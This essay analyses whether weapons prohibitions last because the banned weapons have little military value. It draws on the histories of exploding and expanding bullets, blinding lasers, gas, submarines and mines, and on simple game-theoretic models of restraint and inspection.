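# Military utility and the durability of weapons prohibitions

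## What counts as a weapons prohibition, as military value and as success

A weapons prohibition is a rule between states that forbids using a particular kind of weapon. Stricter prohibitions also forbid making and holding it. Governments agreed on the first modern prohibition at St Petersburg in 1868, banning small exploding projectiles. Since then states have tried to ban or limit expanding bullets, poison gas, submarines, bombing from the air, the size of navies, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Some of these rules have restrained armies for a century or more, while others collapsed in the first large war that tested them.

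A common explanation for why some weapons prohibitions last and others fail is that governments keep their word about weapons they can do without. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) survey past attempts at arms control to judge which limits on military AI might work, and they call military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because "value" and "success" can each mean several things, and with loose enough meanings the claim fits any history.

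### The principle of unnecessary suffering

The introduction to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles* traces the treaty to a bullet that Russian military authorities invented in 1863 to blow up ammunition wagons. The original bullet exploded on hitting something hard, but a version modified in 1867 also exploded on contact with soft material, which in war would mostly mean a human body. Russia proposed a meeting of military delegates, and in 1868 the governments they represented agreed that in wars among themselves they would not use any projectile under 400 grammes that explodes or carries inflammable material.

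In the preamble to the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, the delegates reasoned that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to do this. Arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", or make their death inevitable, go beyond that object, so the delegates concluded that using them is contrary to the laws of humanity. Lawyers now call this the principle of unnecessary suffering.

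The word "uselessly" limits the test to suffering that brings no military advantage. An ordinary rifle bullet causes terrible suffering but passes, because it also takes a soldier out of the fight. An exploding bullet disables the same soldier and only makes the wound worse. The oldest legal ground for banning a weapon therefore includes a judgement about the weapon's added military value, and a weapon that is both cruel and decisive can pass. If governments use this test to choose what to ban, the weapons they ban will tend to be ones that added little military value from the start.

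Almost every state accepts the principle against unnecessary suffering, but states have never agreed on exactly what it excludes. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, traces part of the problem to a translation. Delegates at Brussels in 1874 wrote of weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", which refers to the designer's intention. The English version of the Hague Regulations of 1899 has "of a nature to cause", which seems to refer to the effect, whatever anyone intended. A century after Brussels, some government experts still objected that all suffering in war is unnecessary. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, met the same resistance when it sought a ban on blinding lasers. According to the ICRC's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, many officials doubted that there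 were any limits on the injuries one may inflict on soldiers in battle, and they thought it odd to ban a weapon that neither killed nor struck indiscriminately.

With a principle this loose, states that want to be rid of a particular weapon usually write a rule for that weapon.

### Kinds of rule, and whom they bind

Such rules come in four kinds. A use ban forbids using the weapon in war but lets states make and store it. The parties to the 1899 *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* promised only to "abstain from the use" of such bullets. A possession ban also covers development, production and stockpiling, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 do. A use rule allows the weapon but forbids certain targets or ways of fighting with it, as the submarine agreements of the 1930s did. A quantity limit caps numbers or tonnage, as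 the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for warships. Only use bans and possession bans are prohibitions in the sense defined above, and the other two kinds are included for comparison.

A state under a use ban may lawfully keep full stocks and trained crews, so it can break the rule on the first day of a war, and nobody can tell in peacetime whether it means to. A state under a possession ban has to rebuild its stocks first. Finland has left the Mine Ban Treaty but does not plan to begin producing anti-personnel mines until 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

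Definitions can blur the line between a ban and a use rule. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the mine treaty, though it looks absolute, defines mines in a way that leaves anti-vehicle mines lawful, even those with anti-handling devices that can kill a person. Under the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), states may not use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye. With all other lasers, they need only take feasible precautions to avoid causing such blindness.

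Customary law can bind states that have not joined a treaty. It arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Custom therefore matters most where no treaty rule exists or where a state at war never joined the treaty, as the ICRC (1995) explained. The ban on expanding bullets shows that custom can extend a treaty rule well beyond the states that joined. Only 34 states ratified, joined or succeeded to the 1899 declaration, but the ICRC's *Rule 77. Expanding Bullets* treats the ban as binding on all states, in civil wars as well as wars between states. It cites military manuals, national laws and official statements, many from countries that never joined. The United States is a possible exception, since one US Army legal review would allow such ammunition on "a clear showing of military necessity". The ICRC also has to argue that the general abstention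 is not a coincidence, because an army that goes without a weapon it never wanted is not obeying a rule.

The early treaties bound even their own members loosely. Those of 1868 and 1899 applied only in wars between parties, and once an outsider joined either side, they no longer bound the parties even towards each other. They did not cover colonial campaigns against peoples outside the treaty. The British had found expanding bullets effective in such campaigns, on India's north-western frontier and in Sudan in 1898, and Chas (2026) writes in *Against the laws of humanity* that people thought the bullets indispensable in this kind of fighting. Some governments attached similar conditions to later treaties. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas, would cease to bind them if another nation broke it.

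Under modern humanitarian law, each side must respect the limits on weapons whatever the other does, according to *Methods and means of warfare*, an entry in a guide to that law. The rules in the older cases were conditional, so using a weapon often did not break them.

### Marginal, perceived and demonstrated value

Any weapon that armies buy is useful for something, so the relevant measure for a ban is the weapon's marginal military value, meaning what it adds over the best lawful alternative.

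A sentry facing a gunman can wound or kill him with a rifle, or stop him from aiming with a dazzler, a laser that blinds for a short time. A blinding laser would also stop him from aiming, but it would blind him permanently. That permanence is all it adds to the other two weapons, and it takes effect mostly after the fight is over. It is arguably worth something, since a man blinded for life will not return to the front next month. But the addition is small, and Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the protocol's success to armies being able to get a similar battlefield effect from lawful lasers.

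A weapon's marginal value depends on the alternatives, so it changes when they do and differs between users. Expanding bullets ricochet less and stop a person faster than fully jacketed ones. Several states let their police use them for such reasons, above all to keep a bullet from passing through a suspect into a bystander. An infantryman firing at long range needs these advantages less and has other means available.

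Perceived value is what governments and armed forces believed a weapon was worth when they decided to accept, keep or break a rule. Demonstrated value is what later use or study showed. The two can differ widely, especially for new weapons. Scharre and Lamberth note that the delegates at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 wrote rules on attack from the air without foreseeing how futile defence against aircraft would prove. Perceived value should explain what a government did at a given moment, because it could act only on what it believed then. Demonstrated value helps explain why governments later changed their minds.

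### Four yardsticks of durability

Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as a success when it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use, though success can be partial or temporary. They also cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who defines a successful ban as one that states have enacted and that effectively limits use. Both definitions are sensible, but neither distinguishes a state that wanted the weapon and held back from one that did not want it. Four measures used together come closer to making that distinction.

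The plainest kind of success is compliance in wars between parties to the prohibition, where the rule applies to both sides and each may gain by breaking it. In *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets*, Coupland and Loye (2003) knew of alleged violations but no proven ones.

The behavior of states outside the rule is harder to interpret. If they also abstain, the norm may have spread to them, or the weapon may not be worth having. If they use it freely, they find it valuable, which makes the parties' restraint more impressive. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, all outside the mine treaty, as recent users of anti-personnel mines.

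The most informative test of whether military usefulness weakens a prohibition is whether the prohibition survives after the weapon becomes more valuable. The weapon and the rule stay the same while the military value changes, so one can see how that change affects the prohibition. Such cases are rare, and the clearest is anti-personnel mines since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Withdrawals should be counted separately from breaches, because a state that leaves lawfully commits no breach. No state left the mine treaty between its entry into force in 1999 and 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, have since left. The number of parties fell only from 164 in 2022 to 162 in November 2026, because three other states joined. Ukraine does not fit neatly into either count. It announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty during the war, a step that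 Human Rights Watch calls unlawful, and it has since produced and used the mines while remaining a party.

The argument relies mainly on seven cases. The dates and types below largely follow Scharre and Lamberth, who judged the mine treaty "generally successful, with some exceptions" before countries withdrew from it.

| Weapon | Date | Instrument | Type of rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets | 1899 | Hague Declaration | Use ban | Held on the battlefield; police use remains lawful |
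| Chemical weapons | 1899, 1925, 1993 | Hague Declaration; Geneva Protocol; Chemical Weapons Convention | Use ban, then possession ban | Failed in the First World War, largely held on the battlefields of the Second, with breaches since |
| Bombing from the air | 1899, 1907 | Hague declarations on balloons; Hague rule on undefended cities | Temporary use ban; use rule | The balloon ban was short-lived; the rule on cities failed in the Second World War |
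| Submarines | 1930, 1936 | London Naval Treaty; London Protocol | Use rule | Compliance collapsed in war |
| Size of navies | 1922, 1930, 1936 | Washington and two London naval treaties | Quantity limit | Short-lived |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Ban on use and transfer | Had held as of 2022 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 | Mine Ban Treaty | Possession ban | 94 states destroyed their stocks; five withdrew in 2025–26 |

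The kind of rule, rather than the weapon's military value, could explain the pattern in the table. The rules that lasted are mostly outright bans, and those that failed are mostly use rules and quantity limits. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from a longer list that simple bans do better than regulations of particular uses. But states may write use rules for the weapons they refuse to give up. For example, an attempt to ban submarines in 1921–22 was never ratified, and the use rules came afterwards. The kind of rule is therefore correlated with the weapon's value, and seven cases are too few to separate their effects.

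### A hypothesis that could fail

The hypothesis has two testable parts. The less marginal value governments and armed forces see in a weapon, the longer a prohibition on it will restrain them. When they come to see more value in it, breaches and withdrawals become more likely.

The claim that low military value helps a weapons ban last would be weaker if a ban held through a war between two parties whose general staffs had both judged the weapon valuable and had no good substitute. It would also be weaker if bans on weapons that armies thought little of regularly broke down, or if a weapon gained value and its ban held anyway. One clear case of restraint over a valuable weapon would disprove the strong version of the claim, that states can ban only useless weapons. Scharre and Lamberth already reject that version, using gas as their example. The mere threat of gas has some military value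 because it forces an enemy to fight in masks and protective gear, yet most states have refrained from using it. The weaker version, that low value helps, can be tested only by looking for a pattern across many cases. Fear of retaliation, stigma, clear rules and having few states to bring together could each produce the same pattern. Substitutes are a special case, since a good lawful substitute lowers a weapon's marginal value by definition.

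The test is worthless if a weapon's military value is inferred from whether armies used it. European armies did not use gas against one another on the battlefields of the Second World War. Someone convinced of the hypothesis can conclude that gas must have been of little use, and then cite the episode as confirmation. Had the armies used gas, the same person would have concluded that it must have been valuable, and counted that as confirmation too. A remark made in 1899 by the American naval officer Alfred Mahan, which Watts places at the head of his article, has a similar fault. Mahan observed that people have always called new weapons barbarous and that armed forces have eventually adopted them anyway. The word "eventually" means that a weapon nobody has adopted yet is no counterexample.

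A weapon's military value should be measured independently of whether its ban held. Suitable evidence includes staff studies and trials from before the decision to ban it, and the behaviour of armies in wars the ban did not cover. For expanding bullets, that means British experience in colonial campaigns rather than the scarcity of reported use after 1899. A ban can itself lower a weapon's perceived value, because an army that may not use a weapon stops training with it and improving it, and thirty years later its officers may sincerely think it useless. A low opinion of a weapon is therefore stronger evidence for the hypothesis if it was recorded before the ban.

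## Why low military value should help a ban to hold, and what else might

A government that breaks a weapons prohibition in wartime gains whatever military advantage the weapon adds to its lawful arms, but it risks condemnation abroad, trouble in its own ranks and an enemy who starts using the same weapon. If the weapon adds little, even a small risk should deter the government. A simple game-theoretic model makes this reasoning exact and shows how much depends on things other than the weapon's value.

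### A game of repeated restraint

The game is an illustration, not a description of any particular war. Two countries fight over many rounds, and in each round both decide whether to use a prohibited weapon. A country that uses it gains v, the weapon's marginal military value, and loses k, which covers stigma and practical trouble such as handling dangerous shells. A country whose enemy uses it loses h. If neither uses it, both get zero. Each government gives the next round a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the current one. After one breach, both countries use the weapon in every later round.

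A country that keeps the ban gets zero in every round. A country that breaks it gets v − k now and in every later round, because it goes on using the weapon, but from the next round it also suffers h. An amount x in every round from now on is worth x + δx + δ²x and so on, which adds up to x/(1 − δ). If the payments start one round later, they are worth δx/(1 − δ). Breaking the ban is therefore worth

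(v − k)/(1 − δ) − δh/(1 − δ).

Restraint pays when this is zero or less. Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives

v − k ≤ δh.

The left side is the net gain from using the weapon, and the right side is the harm the enemy would do by retaliating in kind, reduced slightly because the retaliation comes one round later.

If v is no larger than k, a government gains nothing by using the weapon, even against an enemy that could never retaliate, so the ban holds without enforcement. If v − k is above zero but no more than δh, both governments would like to use the weapon, and each holds back only because the other would retaliate. If v − k exceeds δh, the threat of retaliation is too weak and the ban fails. The table shows four cases with δ = 0.8.

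| v | k | h | Net gain (v − k) | Threat (δh) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | any | 0 | any | Holds without a threat |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | Holds because the enemy would answer |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Fails |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1.6 | Fails |

Raising v while holding everything else fixed eventually breaks any ban, which is the main argument for military value as an explanation. But in the middle range, value alone does not decide the outcome. At v = 3, the table includes one ban that holds and one that fails.

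The condition must also hold for each side separately. Suppose a weapon is worth 3 to one country, while the other has a good substitute and would lose more than it gained by using the weapon. The second country would not answer a breach in kind, and the first, knowing this, breaks the ban. Low military value therefore helps a ban when it applies to both sides, but can weaken the ban when it applies to only one.

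The political scientist James Morrow (2009) reaches the same result in *Modeling Minutia* with a fuller model, which treats a war as a series of battles in which either side can break the laws of war to improve its odds. If neither side gains by violating, they need no agreement. If only one gains, the other's threat to violate in return is not credible, because it would not want to carry out the threat. Reciprocity can sustain an agreement only when both sides gain from their own violations but lose more from the enemy's. Retaliation by other means, such as heavier bombing, might deter violations when only one side gains from them, though neither Morrow's model nor the simple game allows for it.

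### Loosening the assumptions

In the game, v and h are unrelated, but in war one side's advantage is largely the other's loss. Suppose two enemies are equal and a weapon's only harm is the advantage it gives its user, so that h = v. The condition becomes v ≤ k/(1 − δ), and with k = 1 and δ = 0.8 the ban holds up to v = 5. Without retaliation it would fail once v passed 1. Because a more valuable weapon is also more frightening in enemy hands, rising value weakens a ban more slowly than it would if h stayed fixed.

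The same reasoning limits the case with v = 8 and h = 2, in which a country would rather fight a war where both sides use the weapon than one where neither does. Morrow shows that the two sides cannot both have this preference, because violations raise everyone's costs and cannot raise both sides' chances of winning. A weapon that valuable must therefore favour one side. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) gives the example of submarines in the world wars, which helped one side much more than the other.

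A threat of retaliation also needs time to take effect. With v − k = 2 and h = 4, restraint requires δ to be at least 0.5, and δ falls as the war nears its end. In Morrow's model an agreement is hardest to keep for a side one battle away from victory. That side keeps it when

(1 − q)(R − P) ≥ r(1 − P) − d.

Here q is the army's chance of winning the battle without violations, r is how much violating would raise that chance, d is the loss it suffers from its own violations, and victory is worth 1. If it loses the battle, the rest of the war is worth R to it if restraint holds and P if both sides violate. The left side of the inequality is the chance of facing retaliation multiplied by the damage retaliation would do. A stronger army has a higher q and so less to fear from retaliation, which makes it more likely to break the agreement.

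Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* (2014) reports a statistical study of twentieth-century wars in which violations came early, although the reasoning above might lead one to expect bans to collapse late, when one side is about to win. Morrow argues in draft chapters that a government that gains by violating has nothing to gain by waiting. The early timing suggests that most violators had v − k above δh from the start, and that governments that had held back seldom began violating as victory approached. The study is only indirect evidence about weapons bans, however, because it also covers prisoners, civilians and shipping.

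Breaches can also go unnoticed. If the enemy detects a breach with probability p in each round, the condition becomes v − k ≤ pδh/(1 − δ + pδ). For the weapon with v = 3, k = 1 and h = 4, restraint fails if p is below one in four. Undetected breaches are a bigger problem for bans on secret stockpiles than for bans on use in battle, because troops under attack usually know what has hit them. However, they often cannot know whether the enemy government ordered a violation or a few soldiers committed it on their own.

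That uncertainty makes the game's harsh punishment risky, since a single mistake would end restraint for good. A milder response, in which both sides use the weapon for one round and then stop, would let restraint survive mistakes but would deter less. The condition tightens to v − k ≤ δh/(1 + δ), which the same weapon no longer meets because its net gain of 2 exceeds the threat of about 1.8. Morrow describes armies as facing both dangers, since a strong response can start a spiral that neither side wants and no response invites more violations.

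Governments may not know v either, and a ban on a new weapon can depend on that uncertainty. Suppose a general staff thinks an untried weapon is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5, with k = 1 and h = 4. It expects a net gain of 2, which is below the threat of 3.2, so it keeps the ban. If tests or another country's war then show that the true value is 5, the net gain rises to 4 and the ban fails.

### When inspection gives away too much

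Bans on making or storing weapons require each government to find out what is happening inside the other's country, which use bans mostly do not. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their arms, even though an arms race costs both sides money and changes little that they could not have negotiated.

In their model one state can secretly invest in a weapon, and its rival can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Under a deal the first state refrains, and the rival rewards it with better terms in whatever they are disputing. Let c be the cost of investing, λ the chance that one period's investment produces the weapon, and τ the chance that the rival notices an investment that has not yet succeeded. Without inspections, a deal is possible when

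δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c.

S is what the two states together save by avoiding the arms race or war, and it is the most the rival can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if caught. The term in brackets is the chance of losing the reward, since a finished weapon is always discovered and an unfinished one is discovered with probability τ.

A more useful weapon increases G, so thus far military value works as it does in the simple game. But a state can raise τ by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the rival would spot cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by agreeing, and both sides would save money. They show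 in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

Inspectors who check for banned weapons may also learn where to aim a strike or how weak the inspected state's army is. If a rival needs more access to be sure of compliance than that state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the security office that hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

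Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards that spies and reporters could watch. They did not agree on similar limits for aircraft or armies, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have detected the change. The British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed that some stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level". Battleships were among the most prized weapons of the time, so judging by military value alone, one would have expected them to be harder to limit than aircraft or armies.

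In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections at its own sites. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles succeeded with a narrower inspection scheme, which included a factory sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

These cases better explain which deals states make than how long the deals last. The naval treaties ended in the mid-1930s although battleships were as easy to count as before, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political change in Germany and Japan. They add that the arms races in their three settings make up about 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how large the arms races were, but not how often fear of inspection blocked an agreement.

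### Stigma, clear lines and the number of states

In the simple game, stigma is part of k. If v = 3, k = 3 and h = 0, the ban holds without any threat. The utility account treats k as small and fixed, while the stigma account treats it as the main variable, which campaigns and long habit can raise. Governments may then give up a useful weapon even against an enemy who cannot retaliate, as the political scientist Richard Price has argued about chemical weapons. In a stronger version of the stigma account, officials never make this calculation, because they see the weapon as something that civilised armies do not use. Military culture can also affect v, since officers' traditions shape their view of what a weapon is worth, as Jeffrey Legro has argued.

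Morrow objects to accounts of this kind because scholars often infer a norm from behaviour and then use it to explain the same behaviour. Officials' statements help only a little, because officials choose their public reasons for effect. Evidence of stigma, like evidence of military value, has to come from sources other than the record of compliance.

Scharre and Lamberth think fear of reprisal, rather than disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. But the two motives are hard to separate. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* describes soldiers who treat prisoners well partly so that others will see them as lawful and treat them well in return.

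Clear lines matter because restraint is not the only stable outcome in the middle range. If each side expects the other to use the weapon, both use it, since v is larger than k. Even when the inequality makes restraint possible, each side still has to expect it of the other. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a well-known argument by the economist Thomas Schelling that "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" is a line both sides can recognise without discussion. Schelling thought the Geneva Protocol gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose, under threat of retaliation, but he did not think it kept gas out of the Second World War by itself.

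Vague rules are also easier for states to interpret in their own favor. Morrow recalls that in 1602 Geneva executed 13 prisoners from a failed attack by the Duke of Savoy, and that Genevans still defend this by arguing that the duke had not declared war. Treaties leave less room for such arguments and let each side declare its intentions. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* found that reciprocity is stronger when both warring parties have ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified were also more likely to comply, while ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved.

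The number of states matters because the condition has to hold for each of them. If each state independently had a 90 per cent chance of meeting it, the chance that all of them would meet it is 59 per cent for five states and 12 per cent for twenty. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, since a breach in one war need not end restraint in another. A large membership may even help, because more governments are committed to condemning a breach, which raises k.

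Finally, a government may want to follow a rule that its soldiers break. Morrow found that average compliance varies across the laws of war according to how much scope individuals have to violate them. A soldier can shoot a prisoner without orders, but a gas attack requires planning by commanders. Some rules may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the forbidden act's value to the state.

Each of these accounts leads to predictions that military value alone would not. The retaliation account is the hardest to separate from the utility account, because an enemy too poor to retaliate in kind may also be too poor to protect its troops, which makes the weapon more valuable against it.

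| Account | Prediction beyond military value | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | A government spares an enemy who could answer in kind and uses the same weapon on one who could not | Restraint towards enemies who could not answer, over a weapon that the general staff rated highly |
| Cost of inspection | States limit valuable weapons that outsiders can count, and fail to limit minor ones kept among military secrets | Lasting limits on hidden weapons between rivals who refuse inspection |
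| Stigma | Governments forgo a useful weapon even against a helpless enemy, and those that use it deny it | Open, unembarrassed use wherever nobody can retaliate |
| Clear lines | An outright ban outlasts a partial limit on an equally valuable weapon | Partial limits that last as long as outright bans |
| Number of states | Of two equally valuable weapons, the one that fewer states can make stays restricted for longer | Equal durability however many states can make the weapon |
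| Military discipline | Soldiers often break rules that they can break without orders, even when their government gains nothing | Equal compliance whether or not a violation needs orders |

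## Expanding bullets, exploding bullets and blinding lasers

The bans on expanding bullets, exploding bullets and blinding lasers restrict only how a weapon may wound, so an army that obeys them can still shoot its enemies. Even so, armies have valued these weapons. Britain considered expanding bullets essential in its colonial wars, exploding bullets became valuable once armies had aircraft to shoot down, and six weeks before states agreed to ban blinding lasers, the US Army ordered a portable laser that could blind people. The value of these weapons differed between countries and changed over time, so their histories can help to separate the effect of military value from the effects of stigma, substitutes and fear of retaliation.

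### The case for the dum-dum

Late in the nineteenth century the British army replaced its .45-inch rifles with .303-inch rifles, which fired lighter, faster bullets in a hard metal jacket. These bullets often passed straight through a man and left a narrow wound, and British soldiers on India's north-western frontier complained that men they had hit kept charging. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, then made a bullet whose jacket left the tip of the soft lead core uncovered. The lead flattened when it hit a body, so the bullet was more likely to stop inside and release all its energy there. This effect made the bullet better at stopping a charging man and also caused larger, more severe wounds.

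At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the British delegate Sir John Ardagh defended the dum-dum bullet by arguing that a wounded European soldier would stop fighting and wait for help, while a "savage" would keep coming after two or three hits. The British also attacked the evidence against the bullet. Much of it came from the German surgeon Paul von Bruns, who had fired soft-nosed bullets into animal carcasses, but his bullets were not dum-dums. Captain William Crozier of the United States supported Britain and objected that nobody had shown the dum-dum to be needlessly cruel.

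According to Watts, the British and American delegates also insisted that armies without expanding bullets would simply adopt larger calibres to recover the lost stopping power. They meant this as a reason not to bother with a ban. But if a good substitute helps a ban to last, as the utility account implies, it was also a reason to expect this ban to last.

The conference voted for the ban by 22 to 2. Carnahan (1996), in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, quotes the historian Barbara Tuchman's explanation that the delegates had achieved almost nothing else on new weapons and were glad to outlaw something, especially something British. Few other armies used expanding bullets, so most governments gave up nothing they already had.

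Carnahan, a former US Air Force lawyer who had reviewed the legality of weapons, thinks prejudice does not fully explain the vote. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Turkey were imperial powers too, and all of them voted for the ban. He concludes that they did not find the dum-dum particularly useful, and that it met a need specific to the British fighting Afghans and the Americans fighting Moros in the Philippines. The delegates could hardly have written an exception for two peoples by name, so they had to choose between banning the bullet everywhere and accepting worse wounds in every war.

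Carnahan's evidence dates from the time of the ban, so it is better than an inference from later compliance. However, a government may also support a ban because it will hurt a rival more than itself. The votes show that most powers saw little value in the bullet for their own armies, but Britain plainly valued it.

### Why Britain gave it up

Britain refused to join the declaration in 1899 and acceded in August 1907. Even then it could lawfully have kept using dum-dums against the Afghans, because the declaration applied only between parties. The United States never joined. Carnahan writes that both countries nevertheless abandoned the bullet for all purposes. In the simple game of the previous section, a country whose enemy cannot retaliate in kind should keep using a weapon it values. Either Britain had come to value the bullet less, or something other than retaliation deterred Britain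 from using it.

Carnahan favours the first explanation and takes the abandonment as a sign that the bullet had little military value. But he also says that continued use could have embarrassed both governments at home and abroad. Such embarrassment is a form of stigma, so his evidence fits both accounts.

Other evidence suggests that Britain still valued the bullet. In 1907 its military delegates advised joining the ban only if it became universal, because they feared facing an enemy whose bullets stopped men better than their own. Public opinion also seems to have mattered. British newspapers had defended the dum-dum before the conference, but when the army went to war with the Boers later in 1899, the *Daily Mail* praised the government for going back to the older bullet. Fear of retaliation may also have contributed to British restraint in that war, since the Boers had modern rifles and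 could have used expanding bullets too.

Substitutes made the expanding bullet easier to give up. The US Army later developed a .45-calibre automatic pistol, which fired a heavy, slow bullet with great stopping power. Carnahan describes it as a replacement for the dum-dum, which is what the delegates had predicted in 1899. The ban also left armies free to cause severe wounds in other ways. Germany adopted a pointed rifle bullet that tended to tumble inside the body, and in 1914 a British military surgeon remarked on the irony of calling it more humane than the expanding bullets Britain had given up.

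### Exceptions and the American position

States have mostly kept to the ban since then. Watts describes compliance as relatively strong but says the number of exceptions is growing. One probably covers hostage rescue, where a bullet that stays in its target is less likely to hit the hostage behind. Another probably covers open-tip sniper ammunition, which is more accurate at long range and so reduces the danger to bystanders. An ordinary jacketed bullet is a poor substitute in both situations, so the pressure for exceptions has come from uses where the banned feature, or something close to it, is most useful.

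The exceptions also appear in criminal law. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to use expanding bullets in wars between states, and a 2010 review conference extended the crime to civil wars. Under the court's definition, the person using the bullet must know that it would "uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect". Watts reads this as excluding the use of expanding bullets to reduce overall harm. A police marksman who used one while working with soldiers in a hostage rescue would probably not commit the crime, but a soldier who cut open his bullets to make worse wounds would.

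American policy has moved away from the ban. In 1974 the United States said it would abide by the terms of the 1899 declaration, although it was not a party. A US Army legal memorandum published in 1991 still accepted those terms for wars between states. But the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* treats expanding bullets as lawful unless they are "calculated to cause superfluous injury", and an official review in 2013 concluded that the ban is not customary law. The department presents this as the long-standing American position, which is hard to reconcile with the 1974 statement. Its policy covers pistol and rifle ammunition alike, so American forces may use hollow-point handgun rounds, which expand on impact, under the same condition.

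The Defense Department also says that armies seldom use expanding bullets because of safety concerns and the risk that weapons will malfunction. The ICRC counts this restraint as evidence of customary law, but if the Department's explanation is right, it shows only that most armies have little interest in the bullets.

That may be changing in close-range fighting. Some American troops have complained that their standard rifle bullet works poorly at the short ranges typical of combat in cities, and some lawyers argue that expanding bullets would stop a suicide bomber more reliably. Ardagh made a similar argument about a different enemy. Other governments have not been eager to settle the question. At United Nations meetings between 1997 and 2001, delegates rejected a proposal for an international facility to test the wounding effects of small bullets and kept the subject off the agenda of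 the next review of the conventional weapons treaty.

### How aircraft eroded the 400-gram limit

The 1868 ban on exploding bullets has the same legal basis as the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, and both bound their members only in wars with one another. But the 1868 declaration, which nineteen states joined, set its limit by weight, regardless of the target. Shells of more than 400 grammes remained lawful, though they were no less deadly.

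Carnahan notes that the text contains no exception for shooting at equipment, although the original bullet was meant for use against ammunition wagons. The delegates may have had only human targets in mind, since their preamble is about disabling men, but the phrase "any projectile" suggests they meant every target. The question did not matter for the rest of the century because no army tried to use such bullets against equipment.

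In the First World War, fighter pilots found that explosive and incendiary bullets destroyed enemy aircraft far better than ordinary ones. Germany at first threatened to execute captured Allied airmen as war criminals for using them, but it held no trials and then gave its own pilots similar ammunition. By 1916 both sides were using such ammunition in the air without serious protest, and air forces used it again in the Second World War and afterwards.

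Lawyers then adjusted the rule to fit the practice. In 1922 and 1923, a commission of jurists drafted rules on air warfare that allowed explosive bullets "by or against aircraft" even for states bound by the 1868 declaration. States allowed these bullets for destroying machines, but a pilot cannot change ammunition in flight, so when he attacks troops on the ground he fires whatever the aircraft carries. Carnahan accepts this as unavoidable, although he points out that aircraft have caused most of the wounds from such bullets by strafing soldiers, whom the 1868 delegates had wanted to protect.

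Several armies adopted 12.7-millimetre rounds that explode on hitting a hard surface, for use against lightly armoured vehicles. These rounds weigh far less than the 400-gramme threshold in the 1868 ban, and they injure the people inside the vehicle. Governments that had bought them argued that the ban did not apply because the rounds were meant for equipment. The Rome Statute lists the use of expanding bullets as a war crime, but not the use of exploding ones.

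States now disagree about how much of the ban still applies. The ICRC holds that customary law forbids using exploding bullets against people. The United States rejects this and appears to accept a ban only on bullets made specifically to explode in the human body. Watts reports that many regard the original 400-gram rule as obsolete. He thinks the safest conclusion is that custom forbids only rounds designed or used to explode on contact with human tissue, although the remaining treaty parties may have stricter obligations to one another.

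The text of the ban did not exempt air combat, and the German threat of executions shows that at least one government first thought the ban applied there. Carnahan quotes the jurist Georg Schwarzenberger to the effect that the delegates of 1868 could not have meant to regulate air combat, in which case nobody broke the ban. This objection has some force, since the delegates had never considered such combat. But states could have kept the rule as written and accepted less effective guns on their aircraft, and they chose the more effective guns instead.

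The outcome fits poorly with the theory that clear lines make a ban last. The rule on expanding bullets has lasted better than the weight limit on exploding ones, even though a limit in grammes is about as clear as a rule can be and lawyers can argue for years about whether a bullet expands "easily". Military value explains the difference more convincingly. An exploding bullet is much better than an ordinary one against an aircraft or a vehicle, but against a person it mainly makes the wound worse. States gave up the weight limit where exploding bullets had become valuable and kept some of it elsewhere.

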